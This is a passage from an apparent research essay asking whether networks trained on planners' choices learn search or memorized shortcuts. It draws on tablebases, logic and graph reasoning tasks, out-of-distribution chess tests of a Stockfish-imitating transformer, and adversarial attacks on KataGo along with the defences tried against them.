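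An endgame tablebase records the outcome of every position with a small number of pieces. A program builds it backward from checkmate, starting by marking each checkmate as lost for the player to move. It then repeatedly marks a position as won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and as lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. When no more positions change, the rest are draws. The Syzygy tablebases, which many engines use, are complete for up to seven pieces, including the kings. They cover about 424 trillion positions in about 18 terabytes.

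With such a table, a program can reproduce the result of a perfect search with almost no searching. It looks up the position after each legal move and picks the move with the best result. Syzygy saves space by leaving out some results that a program can recover by trying captures, so a little search remains. The longest known win with seven pieces takes 549 moves against the best defence, ignoring the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. With a table that records the distance to checkmate, a program can find the first of those moves at once.

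Storing an answer for every position works only when there are few enough positions to list. The Syzygy files take about 1 gigabyte for up to five pieces, 150 gigabytes for up to six and 18 terabytes for up to seven. If that growth continues, the files for up to eight pieces will take about 2 petabytes, and a chess game starts with 32 pieces. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the largest student could hold only about 120 megabytes, an eighth of the size of the five-piece files.

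The tablebases also exploit patterns. Neighbouring positions often have the same result, so compression reduces storage to only about a third of a bit per position. This compression is lossless, whereas a student may get the exceptions to its stored patterns wrong.

### What human players remember

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner for five seconds each. When the positions came from real games, the master could put about 16 pieces back in place, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces were placed at random, all three remembered only a few. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognize familiar groups of pieces, or chunks. Estimates from the period put the number of chunks a master knows in the tens of thousands. Chase and Simon proposed that these chunks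 also bring plausible moves to mind, much as a cached heuristic links a pattern to an action.

The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had earlier found that grandmasters did not search much deeper than weaker experts, which seemed to support this view. Later studies suggested a larger role for planning. Dennis Holding and Robert Reynolds (1982) showed players random positions and found that stronger players remembered them no better than weaker ones but still chose better moves. Familiar chunks can hardly explain that advantage, although general knowledge of how pieces work together might.

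In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), Bas van Opheusden and colleagues studied a simpler game in which players try to get four pieces in a row. They fitted people's moves with a model that combines heuristic evaluation and tree search, and found that stronger players planned further ahead. Stronger players also remembered boards more accurately, so a person's good memory for patterns is not evidence against search.

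## Where shortcuts fail when a reasoning task grows or its structure changes

Memorized patterns help only when new cases resemble old ones. A search should also work on unfamiliar cases, so a network's mistakes on them are evidence of which method it uses. Those mistakes are easiest to interpret in small reasoning tasks, where a known algorithm always gives the right answer and researchers can change one feature of the problems at a time.

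### What each view predicts

The table compares three methods under four kinds of change. A searcher's "model" is whatever it uses to predict the result of an action.

| Change from training | Cached heuristics | Look-ahead of limited depth | Open-ended search with a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases, same statistics | Work | Works | Works |
| Same rules, different statistics | Fail where familiar cues mislead | Works up to its depth | Works |
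| Problems that need more steps | Fail as familiar patterns run out | Works up to a definite depth, then fails | Works, but takes longer |
| A different goal | Still give answers that suited the old goal | Works only if the goal is part of the input | Works once someone supplies the new goal |

These predictions follow from when the optimization happens. According to *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a direct optimizer with enough computing time can depart arbitrarily far from its past behavior, while an amortized one depends entirely on how well its learned function extends to new cases. Even with unlimited computation, the direct optimizer finds the best solution, while the amortized one perfectly estimates the solutions in its dataset. A student would then predict its teacher perfectly in situations like those in training, with no guarantee about any others.

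The last row is hard to test. A network that learns to imitate one planner is trained with a single goal. Each graph problem below includes its own destination, so a new destination is just another new case. No experiment in this section tests a network on a kind of goal that was absent from its training.

### The same rules with different statistics

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT, an early transformer language model, on logic problems. Each problem lists facts ("Alice is kind") and rules ("if Alice is kind and tall, she is quiet") and asks whether a statement follows. A simple algorithm solves every problem: apply each rule whose conditions hold, add the conclusions to the facts, and repeat. The problems need at most six repetitions. The researchers also set BERT's parameters by hand so that each layer after the first performed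 one repetition. This version solved every problem that needed up to ten repetitions, so the network had enough capacity for the algorithm.

Two methods generated the training problems. The "rule-first" method picks facts and rules at random and then works out which statements follow. The "label-first" method decides at random which statements are true and then picks facts and rules that fit. Both can produce every problem in the set, but with different frequencies.

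| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

After training on both kinds of problem, the network did well on both. But when the researchers slightly changed the label-first method to allow more alternative proofs, its accuracy at six steps fell to 55.2 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip.

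The network used the number of rules as a cue. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so a statement is more likely to be provable when there are more rules. In the rule-first data, the right answer is "true" for 49.9 percent of problems with 38 rules and for 92.7 percent of problems with 80 rules. A network could therefore get more than 90 percent of the 80-rule problems right by always answering "true".

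The cue misleads when there are many rules but none can be used. Suppose the only fact is "Alice is kind", and each of the 80 rules requires at least one other fact. No rule applies, so it doesn't follow that Alice is quiet, but the rule count still points strongly to "true".

To check whether BERT used the number of rules as a cue, Zhang and colleagues selected rule-first problems so that half were true at each rule count up to 80. On these balanced problems, the original network's accuracy at six steps fell from 95.5 to 88.3 percent. Training on the balanced problems raised accuracy on label-first problems at six steps from 57.3 to 68.1 percent. Most of the failure remained, so the rule count was only one of several cues.

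Removing several cues at once quickly becomes expensive. If a share $p$ of the problems with certain features are true, a balanced set can keep only a share $2(1-p)$ of them, so the researchers have to generate

$$\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many problems as they want to keep. Among rule-first problems with 15 facts, 90.8 percent are true, which requires 5.5 times as many. Among those that also have a particular average rule length and exactly 58 rules, 99.1 percent are true, which requires about 56 times as many. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can identify and remove every such cue.

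A similar shortcut appears in graphs, which are nodes joined by links. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers to say which pairs of nodes are connected by some path. The training graphs had 20 nodes, and each possible link had an 8 percent chance of being present. The transformers classified every pair correctly in almost all new random graphs, but in almost none of the graphs made of two separate chains, or of two separate groups with every node linked to every other node in its group.

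An analysis of a simplified transformer suggests that it learns to count links. In a random graph, two nodes with many links each are probably connected. But in a graph made of two separate groups of ten nodes, where every node is linked to the other nine in its group, more than half of all pairs are split between the groups and therefore unconnected.

### Problems that need more steps

To follow a line of play, a planner has to track how each move changes the situation. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied this skill in automata, simple machines that move between a few states, such as a light switch that each input either flips or leaves alone. A transformer with a few layers can't track the switch through 100 inputs by updating its state 100 times, one after another, but it can count the flips in parallel and check whether the total is odd.

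Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata. For every automaton, the best network reached more than 99 percent accuracy on new sequences of 100 inputs. They also proved that a transformer can simulate any automaton with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

Unlike the number of rules in a logic problem, the number of flips determines the answer exactly. Even so, accuracy fell when flips became more or less common than in training, and it fell sharply on longer sequences. The researchers attribute this to the network learning which totals are odd from the totals that occur in training. If each of 100 inputs flips the switch with a probability of one half, the final total is between 35 and 65 in 99.8 percent of sequences, so the network gets almost no examples from which to learn whether a total like 90 is odd.

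Transformers stayed perfectly accurate in both tests when the researchers trained them to write the switch's state after every input and to rely mainly on recent text. A recurrent network, which updates its state at each input anyway, was also perfectly accurate.

Large language models did not benefit in the same way in *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023). One task was multiplication, which the paper broke down into a graph of small operations. For $7\times 49$, these are $7\times 9=63$, write 3 and carry 6, then $7\times 4+6=34$, which gives 343. After training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. It showed the same pattern when trained on written-out calculations, and failed completely on larger problems. Training for 60 passes through the data,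 which cost $50,000, didn't help either.

Dziri and colleagues propose that the models match fragments of a calculation to fragments from training. The partial calculations behind correct answers had appeared in training much more often than those behind wrong answers. The models also learned partial shortcuts, such as working out the last digit of a product from the last digits of the two numbers. In one set of larger multiplications, 82.3 percent of the correct final answers followed written work with at least one error, so the written steps can't have been the only source of those answers.

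The evidence for matching is a correlation, since the researchers couldn't inspect GPT-3's activations. The drop in accuracy on larger problems has another possible cause, which they also analyze. If each of $n$ steps goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ and the model never recovers from an error, it completes the calculation correctly with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

A model that makes an error on 1 percent of steps completes 100 steps correctly only 37 percent of the time. A model that uses the right method but makes occasional slips would therefore also fail on large problems.

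Written steps probably gave different results because the tasks differ. Tracking a switch requires only the latest state and the next input, while long multiplication requires the model to find digits and partial results scattered through a long text. The emphasis on recent text that helped Liu's networks would suit switch tracking better than multiplication.

These results also predate "reasoning models", which developers train to write long chains of thought, often with reinforcement learning. Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. A reasoning model can check its work and start again, so the assumption that it never recovers from errors no longer holds. The 2023 accuracies therefore don't show what current models can do. They are more relevant to a student that has to answer in one forward pass and can't check its work.

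### Failure without any change in the problems

All three methods in the table should handle new cases like those in training, if training finds a method that works. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a simple task where training fails to find one. Several arms lead outward from a central node, and the network has to write the path from the center to a goal at the end of one arm. Only the first step requires a choice, because the arms don't branch. A network can choose the right arm by tracing the links back from the goal.

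The researchers trained transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, on up to 200,000 such graphs. The networks fitted the training data perfectly, but in new graphs they picked the right arm only about as often as chance, which is 20 percent with five arms. The training and test graphs had the same shape and differed only in their node labels and the order of their links.

The networks failed because, during training, they received the correct earlier nodes as input when predicting each node of a path. From the second step on, a network could copy the next node along the arm without planning. Once it learned this, only the first step could still train it to trace the path from the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan confirmed that the networks had learned to copy by starting them on a random arm. The networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, even when it led away from the goal.

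Even small networks solved the task when they wrote the path in reverse, since each node has only one link leading back to the center. Hiding the correct earlier nodes during training also worked on some of the easier graphs. The networks therefore had the capacity to solve the problem, but the original training didn't lead them to the solution.

Later work found the same failure. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) tracked the order in which a network learns the parts of a path. While the network memorized the training answers, its first-step accuracy on new graphs stayed at chance. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also reports chance-level accuracy on graphs of several sizes.

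Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation supports Hubinger and colleagues' worry that half of a search algorithm may be useless. If tracing the path takes $l$ operations and there are $c$ candidates for each, a network that learns only from the first step has to find the one correct combination among $c^l$. With three candidates and five operations, there are 243 combinations, and getting four of the five operations right does no better than chance. Chess is different if training can reward each extra move of look-ahead, as the middle view holds.

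### Networks that search to a fixed depth

Better training data can produce a network that searches. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to take a graph with one-way links, a start and a goal, and output the next node on a path to the goal. They measured difficulty by how many steps the network must follow from the start to determine which branch to take.

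Problems on ordinary random graphs usually have a depth of one or two. A six-layer transformer trained on 883 million of these problems had low accuracy at greater depths, even those that occasionally occurred in training, such as five. The researchers then built graphs in which every depth up to 20 was equally common and simple cues did not help. A transformer trained on these graphs was nearly perfect on all their test sets.

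Saparov and colleagues also trained a transformer on star-shaped graphs with arms of many lengths, and it did reasonably well even on the balanced graphs. It was trained only to predict the next node, the step that Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks failed to learn. The variety of lengths may explain the difference, because a network that can trace two steps already solves the shortest cases. Saparov's team also used thousands of times as many examples as Bachmann and Nagarajan.

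To find out how their network chose, they changed individual attention weights and inputs and recorded which changes affected the answer. They found that the network keeps a set of reachable nodes for every node in the graph. If node 3 is reachable from node 1, and node 5 from node 3, the next layer adds node 5 to the set for node 1. Each layer can merge paths that earlier layers extended, so the distance covered can grow exponentially with the number of layers. This largely meets the test for internal search adapted from Bush and colleagues, since the network represents where different steps lead and uses this to choose.

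When trained on problems that required at most 12 steps, even this network could solve only slightly longer ones, which required 13 or 14 steps. Larger graphs were harder to learn, and adding parameters didn't help. Letting the network write out its search made the task easier to learn, but larger graphs remained difficult.

Ye and colleagues derived an exact limit on how long a connection their simplified transformer can detect. Let $A$ be a matrix with a 1 wherever two nodes are linked or are the same node. The entry of $A^k$ for two nodes is positive if a path of at most $k$ links connects them. One attention layer can multiply three copies of the matrix, turning $A$ into $A^3$, and the next layer can turn $A^3$ into $A^9$. A network with $L$ layers can therefore detect connections up to $3^L$ links long. The researchers proved that a network with no negative weights can't handle every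 graph with longer connections. Trained two-layer networks were reliable only up to 9 links, and three-layer networks only up to 27.

Two layers are enough for paths of up to nine links, the longest in a chain of ten nodes, so the transformers should have handled the graphs of two separate chains. They failed because of their training data. When two nodes are connected by a path longer than nine links, the algorithm wrongly reports that they are unconnected, while counting links often gives the right answer. Ye and colleagues proved that training on graphs with such paths strengthens the link-counting shortcut, and that graphs within the network's limit strengthen the algorithm. When they trained only on graphs within the limit, both simplified and standard transformers learned the algorithm.

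Zhang and colleagues took the failures they found as a sign that networks trained on data tend to learn statistical cues, but Ye and colleagues show that the same network can learn either cues or an algorithm, depending on how hard its training problems are. Neither group tested whether this also holds for planners, but if it does, a student network would be more likely to learn look-ahead from a planner that searches a few moves than from one that searches far beyond what the student's layers can compute.

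### Telling a shallow search from a cache

Someone who expects internal search can object that these failures don't prove its absence. The graph-search network searches and still fails beyond 14 steps.

A network could also search correctly but rely on a faulty model. Suppose a planner used one of Liu's transformers to predict the state of a switch. The planner might compare every possible plan and still choose badly, because the transformer gives the wrong state after 90 flips.

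The objection is correct, but the pattern of errors still provides some evidence. A depth limit should cause failures only on problems that need many steps, and BERT's results in one direction partly fit that pattern. After training on rule-first problems, it solved 96.0 percent of label-first problems that required three steps, but 75.0 percent at five and 57.3 percent at six. It may have learned to chain a few rules and relied on cues for the rest, which fits the middle view.

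The network trained on label-first problems solved 99.0 percent of those that required six steps, but only 66.9 percent of rule-first problems that required one. A depth limit can't explain these errors, because a network that could really chain six rules should have been able to apply one.

A faulty model is harder to rule out, because it could explain almost any wrong answer. Researchers would have to find the network's predictions about future states and correct them. If its choices then became correct, the search was working and the model was wrong. They could also test for a depth limit by giving the network extra steps of computation, as in the Sokoban experiments.

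### Adding search to a routing network

If a network's heuristics become unreliable on larger problems, an outside program can compare several of its suggestions. Camerota Verdù, Castelli and Bortolussi (2025) tried this in *Scaling Combinatorial Optimization Neural Improvement Heuristics with Online Search and Adaptation* on the travelling salesperson problem, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of locations. They used an existing network that had been trained on 100-location problems, learning from rewards rather than from a planner. It starts with a random route and improves it by repeatedly choosing a section to reverse.

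The search program keeps several routes at once. It samples a few different changes to each, lets the network continue for 20 steps from every result, keeps the shortest routes and repeats. The table shows how much longer the final routes were, on average, than the shortest possible ones. For the results in the last column, the program also adjusted a small set of added parameters while solving the test problems.

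| Locations | Network alone | With added search | With search and adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.065% | 0.014% | 0.013% |
| 200 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 31.5% | 20.7% | 11.9% |

The network alone ran for as long as the version with search and made about 12 times as many changes to its routes, so extra time doesn't explain the improvement in the third column. The improvement comes from comparing alternatives, which recovers only part of what the network loses on larger problems.

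This search has an exact model, because the program can measure every route, but it still depends on the network to suggest changes. The best number of alternatives to sample from each route rose from 2 at 200 locations to 12 at 1,000. Camerota Verdù and colleagues think this compensates for the network's less accurate choices. At 1,000 locations, a simpler search that compared routes after every change did better than their method, with routes 14.5 percent too long instead of 20.7 percent. Letting the network make 20 choices in a row is probably too risky when many of those choices are bad.

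A harder version of the task had 500 locations and required each delivery to come after its pickup. A network trained on 100 locations produced routes 341 percent longer than those of a specialized solver. With added search, the excess fell to 66 percent in about a sixth of the time.

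## Where shortcuts fail in board games

None of the networks in these reasoning tasks was predicting a planner's choices, so their failures apply to students only by analogy. Chess allows a more direct test. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) used behavioral cloning to train a student on Stockfish's best moves. The student has the same design as the largest one of Ruoss and colleagues, with 270 million parameters in 16 layers. Before training, they deleted every position with pieces that could only have come from pawn promotion, such as three white queens or two white bishops on squares of the same color. This removed 0.43 percent of the data and put all such boards outside the student's training distribution, although the rules of chess still apply to them.

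### Legal moves and good moves on unfamiliar boards

Some of the test boards come from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns but keeps the bishops on opposite colors and the king between the rooks. On the most extreme boards, White has a king, two to four rooks and three to fifteen knights against a lone king. Each set contains 1,000 boards, except the Chess960 set, which contains 959. The last two columns compare the student's move with the moves Stockfish 17 chooses when searching to a depth of 20.

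| Boards | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary test boards | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles with unusual piece sets | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Bishops on the same color | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
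| Starting positions in any order | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| Knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The student could output any of 1,968 moves, and no program filtered out the illegal ones, so it must have learned rules that carry over to unfamiliar boards. In the puzzles with unusual piece sets, all four of its illegal moves involved a pinned piece, which can't move without exposing its king to check. It chose a legal move in the other 338 puzzles that contained a pinned piece.

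Choosing legal moves doesn't require search. A knight moves the same way however many are on the board, so the same pattern works for every knight. But a student learns to choose legal moves only if its training rewards doing so. Ruoss and colleagues found that a behavioral cloning student chose a legal move on 99.5 percent of test boards. A student that predicted winning percentages did so on only 0.5 percent when it could choose any move, because its training data contained no illegal moves. In normal play, their program restricts it to legal moves.

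The quality of the moves is harder to judge. Unusual piece sets lowered agreement with Stockfish by less than 3 points on puzzles but by about 26 points on other boards. The pieces are equally unfamiliar in both, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain the difference. Mészáros and colleagues point out that a puzzle has only one good move, while other positions often have several. On a board with three queens, for example, many moves may lead to a forced mate, and all forced mates were labeled the same in training. In some of the cases where the student's move differs from Stockfish's, both moves probably win.

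Another feature of these boards makes agreement easier. The player has at most two legal moves on 181 of the 1,000 boards with extra pieces, compared with 35 of the ordinary test boards. A random legal move would match Stockfish's choice on at least about half of those 181 boards, which would account for at least 9 of the student's 30 percentage points. These two distortions work in opposite directions, so we can't tell from the table how much worse the student's moves became.

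Agreement is also a poor measure in the starting positions. At most 20 moves are legal there, and only 12 remain without single-square pawn moves, which neither Stockfish nor the student often plays. A random choice among those 12 would be in Stockfish's top ten about 83 percent of the time, so the student's 88.8 percent is unimpressive. Comparing which moves they play is more informative. The student advanced the c-pawn or d-pawn two squares in 72 percent of the Chess960 positions, compared with 28 percent for Stockfish. Both are standard first moves in ordinary chess, so the student may be applying a cached opening heuristic where it no longer fits.

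The student performs close to chance on the boards with knights and rooks. White has roughly 70 legal moves on such a board, so a random legal move would match Stockfish's first choice 1 or 2 percent of the time and fall in its top ten about 14 percent of the time. White is so far ahead that most of these moves probably still win. The student fails to find Stockfish's preferred way to win, but nobody tested whether it would eventually win from these positions.

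Two further facts limit what we can conclude from the table. First, Stockfish 17 matched the original labels on only 63 of 100 ordinary test boards, so the student's 56.3 percent on such boards is nearly as high as another strong program's score. Second, the student is a fairly weak player. It completely solved 58.8 percent of the familiar puzzles and 54.7 percent of the unfamiliar ones. The largest student of Ruoss and colleagues, which compared all legal moves and trained on sixteen times as many examples per step, solved more than 95 percent of a different puzzle set and might also cope better with unfamiliar boards.

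### Chess960 and Horde

Whole games test a player more than isolated moves do, because the player has to deal with the consequences of its choices. Mészáros and colleagues entered their student in tournaments, where it played 100 games against each of Stockfish's five weakest skill levels, which add noise to the program's choices. Ratings are relative to a tournament average of zero.

| Game | Student's place | Points scored | Rating |
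|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 3rd of 6 | 61% | +88 |
| Chess960 | 5th of 6 | 36% | −110 |
| Horde | 6th of 6 | 15% | −350 |

Compared with the average of the five engines, the student was about 105 points stronger in standard chess and 132 points weaker in Chess960. Stockfish at full strength played the first ten moves for both sides in every Chess960 game, so the student's opening habit can't explain this decline. Something about the later positions, such as unusual placements of the king and rooks, must have been harder for the student.

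In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, while Black has the usual pieces. White wins by checkmate, but Black has to capture everything White has. Stockfish can't play this game because its goal is checkmate, so the researchers used Fairy-Stockfish, a version that supports variants. The student has no input for specifying the new goal.

The student won 31 of its 250 games as White and 45 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but its table shows that 76 is the total for both colors.) Mészáros and colleagues were surprised that the student did better with the new goal than with White's ordinary one. But Black also won 61 percent of the games between the engines, so the student may have done better as Black only because that side was easier. Capturing pieces is also a good habit in ordinary chess, so the student could win some games as Black without adapting to the new goal.

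The decline in Chess960 seemed to disappear on Lichess, where the student played a mixture of people and programs. Its rating was 1550 in standard bullet chess, where players have very little time, and 1571 in Chess960, but only 1178 in Horde. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorized openings and familiar patterns, so they get worse in Chess960 too. Stockfish searches the same way in both games and doesn't get worse.

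The explanation is plausible, but the ratings are weak evidence for it. In bullet, the student scored 44.5 percent against opponents with an average rating of 1572, 14 percent of whom were people. In Chess960, it scored 30 percent against opponents with an average rating of 2041, 57 percent of whom were people. Applying the Elo formula to those averages gives the student ratings of about 1530 and 1890, and the second is far above the published 1571. The Chess960 opponents probably varied widely in strength. Ruoss and colleagues found a clear decline with a student of 9 million parameters, whose Lichess rating against programs fell from 2054 in standard chess to 1539 in Chess960. This fits the suggestion that programs lose less strength than people do, although ratings in different variants aren't directly comparable.

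A student's own moves can also take it outside its training distribution. Miłosz and colleagues note that Leela's network was trained on games played with search. When it plays without search, it chooses different moves and reaches different positions, which may be less like those it trained on. One mistake can therefore make further mistakes more likely.

### Failing to finish won games

The chess networks trained by Ruoss and colleagues sometimes fail to win from an overwhelming advantage, partly because they don't see the game's history. They can't tell when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. A program that searched perfectly from the same input couldn't tell either, so these failures aren't entirely due to a lack of planning.

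The labels cause another part of it. In one game, the 9-million-parameter student could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a move that led to checkmate in five. Both had a label of 100 percent. Large advantages are also hard to distinguish, because Ruoss and colleagues converted Stockfish's score $c$, measured in hundredths of a pawn, into a winning percentage with the formula

$$w=\frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}.$$

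The highest of the 128 bins starts at a win probability of about 99.2 percent, or an advantage of roughly 13 pawns, so any larger advantage falls in the same bin as a forced mate. A student that predicted every label perfectly could still keep switching between winning plans, as could a perfect table that recorded only whether each position was won, drawn or lost.

Wandering makes the game longer and gives a student more chances to make a mistake. Planning would help here, because a player that follows a line to checkmate has a reason to continue it. The causes can be separated by asking what would prevent each failure:

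| Failure | Main cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a position by accident | No game history | Supply the history |
| Wanders between winning plans | Equal labels for all wins | Label wins by their distance from checkmate |
| Lets the opponent force a repetition | No history and too little look-ahead | Supply the history and look further ahead |
| Loses a piece to a short tactic | Too little look-ahead, or a bad evaluation | Search, or learn better evaluations |

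Ruoss and colleagues added two workarounds, a repetition check and Stockfish's help in won positions, but these address only the first two failures. The student still can't plan to avoid a repetition that its opponent can force.

The largest student also makes short tactical mistakes. In one lost game, it captured a pawn with its bishop. The opponent then advanced another pawn, which blocked the bishop's retreat and opened a line for the queen to capture the bishop. Seeing this requires looking only three moves ahead, counting both players' turns. Neither missing history nor tied labels can explain the mistake.

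Other chess programs also show that finishing a won game depends on more than search. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) describes SOLIS, a chess program that ignores game history and gives short and long forced wins the same value. It reached a winning position against Stockfish but allowed a draw by repetition. By contrast, Miłosz and colleagues say that Leela's newer network is already good at winning decided positions without search, though they don't report testing this separately.

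A program can also fail despite searching. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes an earlier version of an engine that often failed to win from good positions before the game-length limit. Its developers had reduced the search in late positions and left most of them out of the main training data. When a game was unfinished at the limit, they used the result of a shallow search as the training target. More unfinished games produced more unreliable targets, which made the engine even worse at finishing. To address this, the developers ran a full search at the cutoff and restored fully searched endgames to the training data.

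The clearest sign of a planning problem comes from language models playing xiangqi, or Chinese chess. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), Google's Gemini chose the reference first move in 45.1 percent of winning positions but won only 22.1 percent of them. The models had access to the game's history, and failed attempts tended to end early, so aimless play can't explain most of these failures. The models could simulate lines of play, but they had to choose the opponent's moves themselves, and the simulator checked only that the moves were legal. A plan could therefore appear to work because the model had chosen weak replies for the opponent. The paper interprets the failures as a lack of real adversarial search but doesn't establish that as the cause.

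### Opponents that look for weaknesses

Ordinary opponents reach a student's weak positions only by chance. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to look for the weak positions of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Like Leela, KataGo combines tree search with a value network and a policy network. The policy network learns to predict the search's results, so it is also a student of a planner.

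The attacking program, or adversary, played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for its move in any position but couldn't see the network's parameters. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. After the researchers blocked this attack with a handwritten rule, a second adversary learned a different one, using about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

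In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The second adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. The adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. KataGo's policy network alone plays about as well as one of Europe's hundred best players. Human amateurs can beat the adversary, so it wins by exploiting a particular weakness, not by playing well in general.

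Adding search helped KataGo surprisingly little. The adversary still won 97.3 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players in ordinary games. The adversary won 82 percent at 1 million positions per move and 72 percent at 10 million, though each of these two figures comes from only 50 games. At 10 million positions, a single move can take over an hour on a powerful home computer.

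The weakness extends beyond one program and one sequence of moves. A Go expert among the researchers learned the attack from game records and won more than 90 percent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program online. He also beat KataGo and another strong program, Leela Zero, when each examined 100,000 positions per move. Wang and colleagues mention that Timbers and colleagues separately trained an opponent that beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90 percent of games when the copy played without search and in 65 percent when it examined 800 positions per move.

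### Why search can repeat a network's mistakes

KataGo relies on its value network to judge the positions where its search stops. Let $V(y)$ be the true value of a position $y$ and $e(y)$ the value network's error. If the search averages its estimates over $N$ positions $y_1,\dots,y_N$ that can follow a move, it rates the move at

$$\hat Q=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}V(y_i)+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e(y_i).$$

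Independent errors tend to cancel out when averaged. With 4,096 positions, their average is typically one sixty-fourth as large as a single error. But if the value network has the same error in every position, averaging doesn't reduce it.

This can change which move the search favors. Suppose, with invented percentages, that KataGo's ring will die unless KataGo plays a rescue move. The rescue gives KataGo a 95 percent chance of winning, and a move elsewhere gives it 3 percent. If the network wrongly treats the ring as safe, the rescue looks slightly wasteful, so the network may estimate 98 percent after the rescue and 99 percent after the other move. The search then favors the losing move unless enough of the lines it examines reach the capture of the ring.

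In the games that Wang and colleagues studied, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent until shortly before it lost the ring, often until one move before. Its policy network also guides the search, so the search may rarely examine the moves that would reveal the danger. Searching 10 million positions instead of 4,096 takes about 2,400 times as much work. If each further move multiplies the number of positions by only three, this extends the search by about seven moves, and the capture may still be too far ahead to find.

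Training probably preserves the mistake for a similar reason. KataGo's network learns from searches that relied on earlier versions of its own value estimates, and an opponent with the same weakness has no reason to attack a ring. Search improves the training targets only where it finds something that the network's estimates don't already reflect.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions where this attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested newer versions of this defense and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table gives the results of ring attacks.

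| Version of KataGo or defense | Positions examined per move | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer instead of a convolutional network | 65,536 | 78% |

In the second defense, an adversary and a version of KataGo took turns training against each other. KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it had trained against, but not new ones that used slightly different rings. People find these differences unimportant, which suggests that KataGo had learned to recognize particular rings instead of learning a general rule for when a ring is in danger.

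The third defense tested a theory from KataGo's developer that convolutional networks, which combine information from neighboring points layer by layer, might learn a local method of judging groups that fails on larger ones. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can directly relate distant parts of the board. The program had the same weakness, so convolution isn't the only cause. They think the remaining explanation is probably training by self-play, although a much deeper transformer might behave differently.

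Search did help against some attacks. A new adversary beat the version from the second defense in 81 percent of games when that version examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4 percent when it examined 4,096. The result therefore depends on whether the search can reach positions where the value network's estimate reflects the danger. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for situations where an agent plays badly and doesn't require training an adversary. The paper contrasts MADRID with the KataGo attack but doesn't offer a defense for KataGo.

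Nobody has reported a comparable attack on the students trained only on Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that their student's choices are mostly deterministic, so opponents might find weaknesses by playing it repeatedly. The student's results against ordinary opponents can't rule this out, since KataGo also looked extremely strong until someone trained an adversary against it.

### How the failures fit the predictions

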